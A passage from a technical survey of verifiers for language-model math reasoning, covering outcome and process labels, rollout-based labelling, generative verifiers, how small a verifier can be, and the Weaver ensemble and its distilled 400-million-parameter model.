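An answer key supplies outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer was right. If a solution contains a mistake but still ends with the right number, the verifier trains on it as a correct solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about a man who uses six face masks a day. A model asked how many he uses every two days got the right answer, 12, by multiplying six by two, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

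Solutions that reach the right final answer through a faulty step are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (the last two are sets of olympiad-level problems). So on the hardest set, about half of the solutions that an answer key labelled correct would be flawed.

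On easy problems, outcome labels alone can teach a verifier to check steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K using only outcome labels, then examined its verdict after each step. The verdicts matched the outcome labels 77% of the time, but matched human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct 85% of the time. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a correct first step doesn't show whether the solution will go wrong later. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they looked only at the final step.

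Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a network can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's. If so, this verifier learned to check individual steps, although it was trained without labels showing which steps were wrong. The error rates fit this explanation: among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% of those chosen by the verifier contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% when a majority vote chose the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics of this kind, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

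### Labels for single steps

A process label marks whether a single step of a solution is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 of these labels from people, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 had written the solutions. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first mistake. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current verifier, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

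The resulting verifier, also built from GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. When it chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on outcome labels and 69.6% for a majority vote.

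The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. To isolate it, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process verifier in place of human labellers. Process labels gave the best small verifiers at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large verifier, which can reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, came second, and labels from the answer key came last. Mislabelled solutions therefore do some harm, but removing them doesn't close the gap with process labels. A process label also shows where the mistake is, whereas a verifier trained on outcome labels has to infer which step went wrong. Labelling mostly convincing wrong solutions reduced the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

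Uesato and colleagues had found much less benefit from process labels about six months earlier. When their process verifier chose the solutions, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for the outcome verifier. Lightman and colleagues attributed the smaller benefit to a lack of data, since Uesato and colleagues had human labels for only 1,560 solutions. The choice of problems probably mattered too, because labelling solutions by their final answers produces few errors on GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues also started their process verifier from the outcome verifier, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

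### Replacing the human labellers

Human step labels are expensive, so many later datasets use rollouts instead. In a rollout, a language model called the completer finishes a solution from the end of a given step. If enough of its attempts reach the answer in the key, the step counts as correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes using a binary search to reduce the number of steps tested. Training needs only the position of the first mistake, so the search tests the middle step, then the middle of the half that contains the mistake, and so on. A 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of 16. Even so, *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that labelling 3,144 steps with a binary search took 36 million generated tokens, or about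 11,600 per step.

The bigger problem is that a rollout measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight completions from each step and, in one version, counted the step as correct if any of them succeeded. If the completer gets from a wrong step to the right answer 20% of the time, by correcting the error or by luck, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 83% of the time, so most such steps are labelled correct. On a hard problem, the completer might succeed only 5% of the time from a correct step. All eight attempts then fail 66% of the time, and the step is labelled wrong.

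Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on step labels from rollouts, from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as a judge, and from Lightman and colleagues' human annotators. They measured how well each verifier chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how it scored on ProcessBench. To score high on ProcessBench, a verifier must both find the first wrong step in flawed solutions and accept sound ones.

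| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench: GSM8K | ProcessBench: Omni-MATH | ProcessBench: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, older public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new dataset | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

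The verifier trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, and it used the least data. Some of that advantage may come from the solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had picked for being convincing. The comparison between the judge and the newer rollouts is cleaner because both labelled the same 860,000 examples. Training on the judge's labels produced a verifier that was better at finding errors on every part of ProcessBench except GSM8K.

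The four verifiers differed little in best-of-8, and none beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. A perfect choice among the eight solutions would have reached 74.7%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out that best-of-N only counts right final answers, so it can favour a verifier that accepts flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues got a much larger gain over a majority vote with a GPT-4 verifier that chose among far more solutions, and the gain grew with the number of solutions.

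Cleaning the labels worked better than collecting more of them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Uncertainty-Based Methods* reports that a model trained on 40,000 examples, chosen because the model was uncertain about them, found errors better than one trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled examples.

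Checking the steps also matters when a verifier's verdict serves as a training reward. The usual automatic reward compares only the final result with the reference answer. *PRIME* (2026) introduces a benchmark of college-level science and engineering problems for verifiers that judge both the derivation and the final result. It then uses verifiers that did well on the benchmark to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 7 to 9 points higher on three sets of competition problems than it did when trained with a reward based on the final result alone.

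### Verifiers that write out their checks

All the trained verifiers above are discriminative. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained open Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to write out a check before giving a verdict. Their method, GenRM, works as follows on GSM8K.

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the generator, writes 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. The answer key sorts them, and the researchers keep at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem.
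2. Gemini then writes a step-by-step check of each solution while looking at another solution that reaches the right answer. The researchers discard any check whose verdict contradicts the answer key.
3. They fine-tune a Gemma model to write these checks, each ending in "Yes" or "No", without seeing the other solution. The same model also trains on writing correct solutions, which improves its checking, as the language-modelling loss did for Cobbe and colleagues.
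4. On a new problem, the verifier writes K checks of each candidate solution, and the candidate's score is the average probability of "Yes":

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x, y, v_i)$$

Here x is the problem, y the solution and v_i the i-th written check. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues normally used 32 checks per solution.

The correct solution in step 2 is important because a bad check can reach the right verdict by chance, so filtering by verdict leaves many bad checks in the data. A 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 91.7% on GSM8K when step 2 included a correct solution and 87.8% when it did not.

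The paper's two best-known results compare accuracy with a verifier to the generator's accuracy on a single attempt. On GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, the same kind of verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, chose among 32 solutions and raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. There it also beat a majority vote and matched the discriminative verifier's best result with only about a sixth as many solutions.

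Most of the generative verifier's advantage over the discriminative one comes from writing out its check before giving a verdict. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" straight away did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and the solution charges $8 for the pair. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair should cost $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

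The GSM8K result takes 16 × 32 = 512 written checks per problem. Checks like these explain why Singhi and colleagues found that written verification takes much more computation than a majority vote. On MATH, their fine-tuned generative verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but the checks took far more computation than this saved. Beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation.

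### A general test, or one generator's habits?

A verifier could score well on familiar problems by learning what makes a solution correct, or by learning what one generator's mistakes tend to look like. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues, since verifiers much smaller than the generator still worked well. One way to tell which a verifier has learned is to change the problems, their difficulty or the generator, and measure how much worse it does.

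Verifiers keep much of their ability to recognise correct solutions when the problems change. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained verifiers only on grade-school problems, then tested them on four sets of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| Questions | Generator, one attempt | Discriminative verifier choosing | Generative verifier choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
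| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Both verifiers help at every difficulty level, and the generative one's advantage grows as the problems get harder. A majority vote would also beat a single attempt, so not all of the gain comes from the verifiers.

Lightman and colleagues compared both verifiers with a majority vote on 234 questions from recent American exams that their models could not have seen. The process verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The outcome verifier's lead over the majority vote came entirely from competition problems similar to those it had trained on. On the 150 questions from Advanced Placement calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the process verifier got about 84% right, the majority vote 77% and the outcome verifier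 72%. The samples are small, but the process verifier did best and the outcome verifier worst in all three subjects. This suggests that the process verifier had learned something more general from step labels.

Harder problems reduce the skill much more. In the comparison of label sources, the verifier trained on human labels, which covered only MATH problems, scored 62.6 on the MATH portion of ProcessBench but 44.3 on Omni-MATH. It passed 86% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 30% of the flawed ones. The verifier trained on the older rollout dataset passed 95% of the sound solutions and found 4% of the errors, so it accepted nearly everything. The verifier trained on the newer rollouts passed only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 91% on GSM8K. This would be expected if it had learned to predict whether the completer would succeed, because the completer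 usually fails on olympiad problems even after a correct step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that many existing process verifiers often gave the lowest score in a solution to the final-answer step. This is another sign that some verifiers rely on a shortcut, because it suggests that they were judging the answer more than the steps leading to it.

There is less evidence on how well verifiers judge solutions from new generators. The exam questions and the GenRM tests used new problems but kept the generator that had written the training solutions. ProcessBench tested a verifier on solutions by Qwen and Llama models after it had been trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels of a GPT-4 model's solutions. On MATH problems it passed 90% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 48% of the flawed ones. It had therefore learned more than the GPT-4 model's habits, although it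 was itself a Qwen model and may have found Qwen solutions easier to judge. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger generators, which suggests that this kind of transfer gets harder as generators improve.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested transfer in a related task, translating logic problems into formal notation. An outcome verifier had an AUC of 0.76 on the kind of data it trained on, but between 0.51 and 0.58 on six other styles of problem. The paper's best generative verifier had an AUC of 0.96 on the kind of data it trained on and between 0.64 and 0.96 on the other six styles. A simpler generative verifier scored 0.60 on one of those styles, where a process verifier scored 0.77, so being generative was not enough by itself. The wrong translations in those six styles were altered copies of correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be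 harder to spot.

### Where the labels' knowledge comes from

A small verifier may owe its skill to training text produced with the help of correct answers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' Gemma verifiers did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge, even though Gemini is the more capable model and wrote their training text. Gemini had a correct solution to refer to when it wrote that text, and its checks were filtered using an answer key, but it had neither when it acted as a judge.

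Human labellers had similar help. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the final answers, and Uesato and colleagues' labellers could see full reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues' experts only had to find errors in solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. This made their marking slower and less reliable, so the researchers gave them reference solutions too. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts couldn't agree.

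When a large model supplies the labels, as the 72-billion-parameter judge did, the small verifier learns to find errors from that model. *SCAN* (2025) calls this distillation, the usual term for training a small model to imitate a large one. A program can also supply the labels. V and colleagues list FOVER, a method that gets its step labels from formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically.

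Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues did something similar for two word puzzles, including sorting words alphabetically. A program wrote out complete and correct checks, such as whether each pair of neighbouring words was in order, and a 2-billion-parameter verifier learned to imitate them on lists of up to four words. When it chose among 32 solutions for longer lists, the average share of puzzles solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. A small model can evidently learn a test that works beyond its training examples if the test is short and someone can write it down, but nobody has such a test for olympiad proofs.

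Several newer methods still depend on reference answers. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a generative verifier by reinforcement learning to judge each step, using step labels derived from checked final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes RL Tango, which trains a generator and a step-checking verifier together and rewards both according to outcomes. *ScalePRM* (2025) instead has a model label steps without a reference answer, and uses more computation on each check to make the labels more reliable. Extra checks can correct occasional mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the new verifier learns it from the labels.

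## How small a verifier can be

In an early comparison, Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, though they normally gave both the same number of parameters. A large generator with a small verifier solved significantly more problems than a small generator with a large verifier. The verifier remained useful even when it was much smaller than the generator.

Some of this effect would appear with any verifier, because a larger generator writes more correct solutions, and even a random choice among its attempts is more often right. The result suggests that extra parameters help more in the generator than in the verifier, but it does not suggest that the verifier's size is unimportant.

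Because small verifiers still worked, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that they relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". One such heuristic might be to reject a solution that never uses one of the numbers in the problem. A small network could easily learn heuristics like this, but they would stop working once a generator no longer made the mistakes they detect. A verifier that checked the reasoning would probably need to be larger. To measure how much a verifier's performance depends on the generator, researchers have to test the same verifiers on solutions from many generators.

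### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind with general-purpose models prompted to act as verifiers. They used 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model served as both a generator and a generative verifier.

The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its solutions that were correct, which measures how well it can solve that problem. The average pass rate of all 15 models measures how easy the problem is, so "hard" means hard for these 15 models. A current frontier model might easily solve many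 of the same problems.

For the verification test, the researchers took eight of each model's 64 solutions to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. Each verifier judged about 530,000 solutions. They report balanced accuracy, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.5.

Across all problems, models that solved more also judged better, and in mathematics the relationship was nearly linear. It looked quite different when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty.

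On medium problems, which the average model solves 40% to 50% of the time, verifying ability still rose linearly with solving ability (correlation above 0.9), but only slowly. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 as a verifier, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 0.7.

On hard problems, with an average pass rate of 10% to 30%, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose at first, then levelled off around 0.65. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern threshold-limited. They think reliable verification requires a certain level of solving ability, and that none of their models reached it on these problems. The best model solved about 60% of the problems in the upper part of this range, so the experiment can't show where the threshold lies or whether there is one.

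On easy problems, models' solving scores saturate, but their accuracy as verifiers still differs. The paper describes the relationship between the two as saturated, which doesn't mean that any verifier will do. On problems with an average pass rate above 90%, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1. On slightly harder problems, with an average pass rate of 80% to 90%, verification improved steadily with solving ability until a model solved about 90% of them, and much faster after that. An operator choosing a verifier for easy problems therefore can't rely on solving scores and has to test how well each candidate verifies.

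### Solving ability that verifiers do not use

A model from Chen and colleagues helps to interpret these numbers. It assumes that the judge only solves the problem and compares answers. If answers are free-text and errors are independent, the judge's balanced accuracy is about (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of problems it solves. The table compares this with Zhou and colleagues' approximate figures for mathematics.

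| Average pass rate on the problems | Verifier | Share it solves | Balanced accuracy | If it only solved and compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 40–50% | A weaker model | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B judged solutions to hard problems about as well as it could have by solving the problems itself and comparing answers. Qwen3-32B, with fewer than half as many parameters, solved more of them but judged no better. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B judged 15 points worse than its solving ability should have allowed. Shared errors could explain some of the shortfall. The verifier also reads the candidate solution before working out its own answer, so a plausible wrong solution may lead it to the same mistake. Either way, a better solver would not necessarily be a much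 better verifier.

The table also shows that parameter count alone can't tell us how small a verifier can be. The 32-billion-parameter model is newer than the 72-billion-parameter one and was at least as good on these problems, both as a solver and as a verifier.

As problems got harder, these verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct solutions (TPR), while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no clear trend. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly gave a probability as 1/3, but GPT-4o, a far stronger model, rejected the answer because GPT-4o had calculated 1/5. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's written checks, and it found them in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems.

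On hard reasoning questions, judging by comparison even did worse than chance, with balanced accuracy below 0.5. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, and it rejects a wrong answer only when the generator picked the other wrong option. If it rejects half of the wrong answers this way, its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With free-text answers, the same verifier would reject nearly everything and score about 0.5.

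### Stronger generators leave fewer visible errors

How well verifiers detected errors depended more on the generator's ability than on the problem's difficulty. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone do not explain the gap. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subject areas.

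A fall of this size removes most of a verifier's value. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct solution. Lowering the TNR from 0.68 to 0.17 then reduces the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 93% to 83%, barely above the 80% without a verifier.

The paper's explanation is that weak generators make errors that are easy to detect. One problem asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2. It then added the probability of that case to those of the even cases and concluded that the sum is always even. A verifier can reject this solution for contradicting itself, without knowing the right answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions,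 basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers, and found fewer of them in solutions from stronger generators. The errors that remain, such as a case left out early on, can leave a solution consistent throughout.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the fall in TNR. If a problem's key is wrong, correct solutions are counted as errors, and accepting them lowers the verifier's TNR. Strong generators would write more of these solutions. Selecting problems that every generator gets "wrong" at least once would also raise the share with faulty keys. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the test, have serious errors, so faulty keys probably explain only a small part of the drop from 68% to 17%.

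TNR also fell as generators improved when the verifier was Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the largest model in the main test. It fell less for two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other verifiers, these two caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones.

The strongest generators in this study included Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are well behind the frontier of 2026. On Hard2Verify, whose generators were closer to that frontier, Llama 3.3 70B caught only about 10% of the wrong steps. Hard2Verify also has harder problems, so the stronger generators may not be the only reason for the low catch rate. Still, the result suggests that a small general-purpose model probably can't check frontier solutions just by following a prompt.

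### When a 7-billion-parameter verifier can replace GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues also measured verifier gain, averaged over problems. When the verifier rejected all 64 solutions to a problem, they used the generator's accuracy as the share correct. They compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B on problems of different difficulty and with weak, medium and strong generators.

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o brought similarly small gains as verifiers, usually 10 points or less, on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. On easy problems, both accepted nearly all the correct solutions and there were few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's extra ability made little difference to its verdicts. With strong generators, both missed most of the errors. On the strongest generator's answers to reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was still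 slightly better overall because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

The smaller model could replace GPT-4o mainly where an operator might do without a verifier. On problems of intermediate difficulty, GPT-4o was clearly better. For example, it brought a substantially larger gain on problems that were hard but not the hardest.

The researchers suggest measuring both verifiers' balanced accuracy on a sample of problems with known answers, and paying for the larger one only if it scores clearly higher. Using this rule in their test, they chose Qwen2.5-7B for the hardest problems and GPT-4o for the next group, and accuracy on separate problems supported both choices. The rule only compares the two verifiers with each other, so an operator still has to check that the better one improves results enough to be worth running.

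### Pairing a small generator with a large verifier

If verifiers catch the errors of weak generators more easily, an operator might do better with a small generator and a large verifier. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before verification, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. With GPT-4o checking both, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

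How small the generator can be depends on how hard the problems are. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, the most economical of three Gemma2 generators had 2 billion parameters on the easiest problems, 9 billion on medium ones and 27 billion on harder ones. On the harder problems, a weak generator writes too few correct solutions for the verifier to find.

This seems compatible with the 2021 result from Cobbe and colleagues that a large generator with a small verifier solves more problems than a small generator with a large verifier. They compared those two pairs, while the Gemma comparison kept the verifier the same and measured how much a larger generator added. The larger generator was still ahead after verification, but by less.

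The paper's case for saving money uses the same 181 problems.

| Setup | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | none | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | none |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

GPT-4o wrote about 193 tokens when it checked a solution and about 2.5 times as many when it solved a problem. The paper gives these figures "per prompt", but the experiment drew 64 solutions to each problem. The 193 tokens must cover one check, because they could not hold 64 written explanations. Checking all 64 solutions would take about 12,000 tokens, 26 times as many as having GPT-4o write one answer. Checking therefore saves tokens only if the system checks solutions one at a time and stops at the first one GPT-4o accepts. With a generator that is right 94% of the time, that will usually be the first or second. The count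 also leaves out the text that GPT-4o has to read, which includes a solution of about 551 tokens.

The generator in this example, Qwen3-4B, is small, but it came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on its own, so the verifier had little to correct.

### Combining many weak verifiers

These verifiers all worked alone and without special training. Weaver, a method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 verifiers, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are prompted judges and others are reward models. In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 solutions to each question.

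Combining verifiers by averaging their scores gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones. In these tests, the best verifier picked a correct solution up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. Weighting verifiers by their accuracy improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but a developer needs enough labelled solutions to measure that accuracy. Weaver estimates the weights from how often the verifiers agree, so it needs very few labels.

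A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and verifier i gives the right verdict with probability a_i whether the solution is correct or not. If two verifiers err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}_{ij}) = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$2P(\text{agree}_{ij}) - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three verifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for finding their three unknown accuracies without any labeled solutions. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of solutions, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 65% for C.

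These accuracies determine how much each verdict counts. If A accepts a solution, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A rejection by B divides the odds by 4, and one by C divides them by about 1.9. If A accepts a solution and both B and C reject it, the odds are still slightly above even, so A's verdict outweighs the other two combined. Weaver applies the same idea to all its verifiers, estimating a separate TPR and TNR for each.

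The equations have a second solution, in which each verifier's accuracy and error rate are swapped. The verifiers' agreement rates fit both solutions, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. It also assumes that the verifiers' verdicts are independent once the answer's correctness is known. If two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the method may overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, and attributed this to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

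| Way of choosing a solution | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution, no choice | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (Pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closes most of the gap to a perfect choice, and its average is slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scores when answering once. Combining verifiers is not always necessary. On MATH-500, the best single reward model reached 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver. But it is hard to know in advance which model is best, and the researchers used the correct answers to identify it.

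Weaver also needs some labels. It uses the correct answers to about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate how many solutions are correct and to set the verifiers' thresholds. The researchers had also used labels to exclude reward models that ranked solutions no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. The average was 79.0% with a fixed threshold instead of one set from labels, and 87.5% with labels for 5% of the questions. For 1%, one table in the paper gives 84.5% and another gives 87.5%.

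Weaver helped smaller models too, but left a much larger generation-verification gap. An 8-billion-parameter Llama generator, with verifiers no larger than itself, averaged 47.2% on its first solution, 57.2% with a majority vote and 70.0% with Weaver, which is slightly better than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. Perfect selection among the solutions would have reached 97.4%, so the gap was 27 points, compared with 4 for the larger models.

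Verifier size is only one possible reason for this difference, because the generator changed too. Multiple-choice questions also make the gap look larger than it is. GPQA questions have four options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right letter. The small generator's Pass@100 was 95.2%, but many of its correct solutions may have been lucky, with reasoning that a careful verifier would reject.

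### The 400-million-parameter verifier

Running 33 verifiers on every solution takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model to imitate them. They started from ModernBERT-Large, which processes text but does not generate it. It has 396 million parameters, about 0.6% as many as the generator. They trained it to take a question and a solution and predict Weaver's estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

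The paper's abstract gives 98.7% as the share of Weaver's accuracy that the small model keeps, but the introduction gives it as the share of Weaver's accuracy gains. The paper also uses 98.2% in both senses. On GPQA, where Weaver's accuracy is 72.1%, keeping 98.2% of that accuracy would mean reaching 70.8%, while keeping 98.2% of Weaver's improvement over a single answer would mean reaching 71.6%.

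Another number in the paper supports the first reading. The small model beat a majority vote by 23.2 points, so it would have scored about 70.6% if the majority vote scored 47.4%, as it did on the full benchmark. So 98.2% is probably a share of accuracy, though the paper doesn't explain where the 98.7% comes from. A share of accuracy is also an easy measure to do well on, since a majority vote with no verifier keeps 66% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA and 82% on average over the four benchmarks.

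The computation figures also look inconsistent. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction, but its figures for 100 solutions are 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full set of verifiers and 1.01 with the small model, a reduction of only 97% (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The 1.01 probably includes generating the solutions. In that case, nearly all of it is generation, because the paper also states that the small model adds only 0.57% to the computation for generation, which matches the ratio of its 400 million parameters to the generator's 70 billion. The small model's own share is then about 0.006 exaFLOPs, over 99.9% less than the 33 verifiers use. Total computation, including generation, falls by about 97%.

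This is the strongest evidence so far that a verifier can be tiny, but the test was narrow. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the small model on 80% of the data from a benchmark and tested it on the other 20%. The test solutions came from the same generator as the training solutions and answered the same kind of question, and the researchers call the result a "task-specific verifier". Coarse cues work best under these conditions. A high score doesn't show that the model would recognise correct solutions in another subject, or errors by another generator.

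The test was also small. A fifth of the paper's 646 GPQA questions is about 130, so the small model's estimated loss of 1.3 points is about two questions, which is too few to distinguish 98.2% from 98.7%.

The small model learned which solutions are correct from the 33 larger verifiers, much as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' step-checkers learned from a 72-billion-parameter judge. It probably could not have worked this out by itself, and it also learns any mistakes that the larger verifiers agree on.

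The larger verifiers also have to run before the small model can replace them. With an 80:20 split on a fixed set of questions, an operator would run all 33 on four fifths of the questions and skip them only on the remaining fifth. The 99.97% saving therefore applies to each later question, and becomes worthwhile when many more questions of the same kind arrive. If the questions change, or a new generator makes different mistakes, the operator may have to run the larger verifiers again to train a new small model.

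## Verifiers built differently from the generator

Weaver's 400-million-parameter verifier is smaller than its generator and also has a different design, which lets it process text but not write it. Verifiers can read the solution's text or the generator's internal activations, and they also differ in how they turn this input into a score. Most of the experiments below used open generators of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most were about mathematics.

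### Two scores from one network

The smallest change of design keeps the network and changes only how it produces a score. Razin and colleagues studied this with the explicit and implicit reward models that they had tested on Hamiltonian cycles. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers at every token, called a hidden state. An explicit reward model has a linear head, which multiplies the hidden state h at the end of the response by a learned vector u:

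$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

An implicit reward model instead scores a response by how much more likely training has made it, measured as a log-probability ratio. Both models start from the same network and train on the same pairs of responses with the same loss, so any difference in accuracy comes from how they compute the score.

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score of a new response, assuming for simplicity that the hidden states stay fixed. With a linear head, the change is proportional to

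$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{+} - h_{-})$$

where h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected training responses. The new response gains if its hidden state is closer to that of the preferred one. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a good answer in different words should gain too.

With the log-probability ratio, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one token more likely can make its synonyms less likely. The score of an answer that says the same thing in different words can therefore fall.

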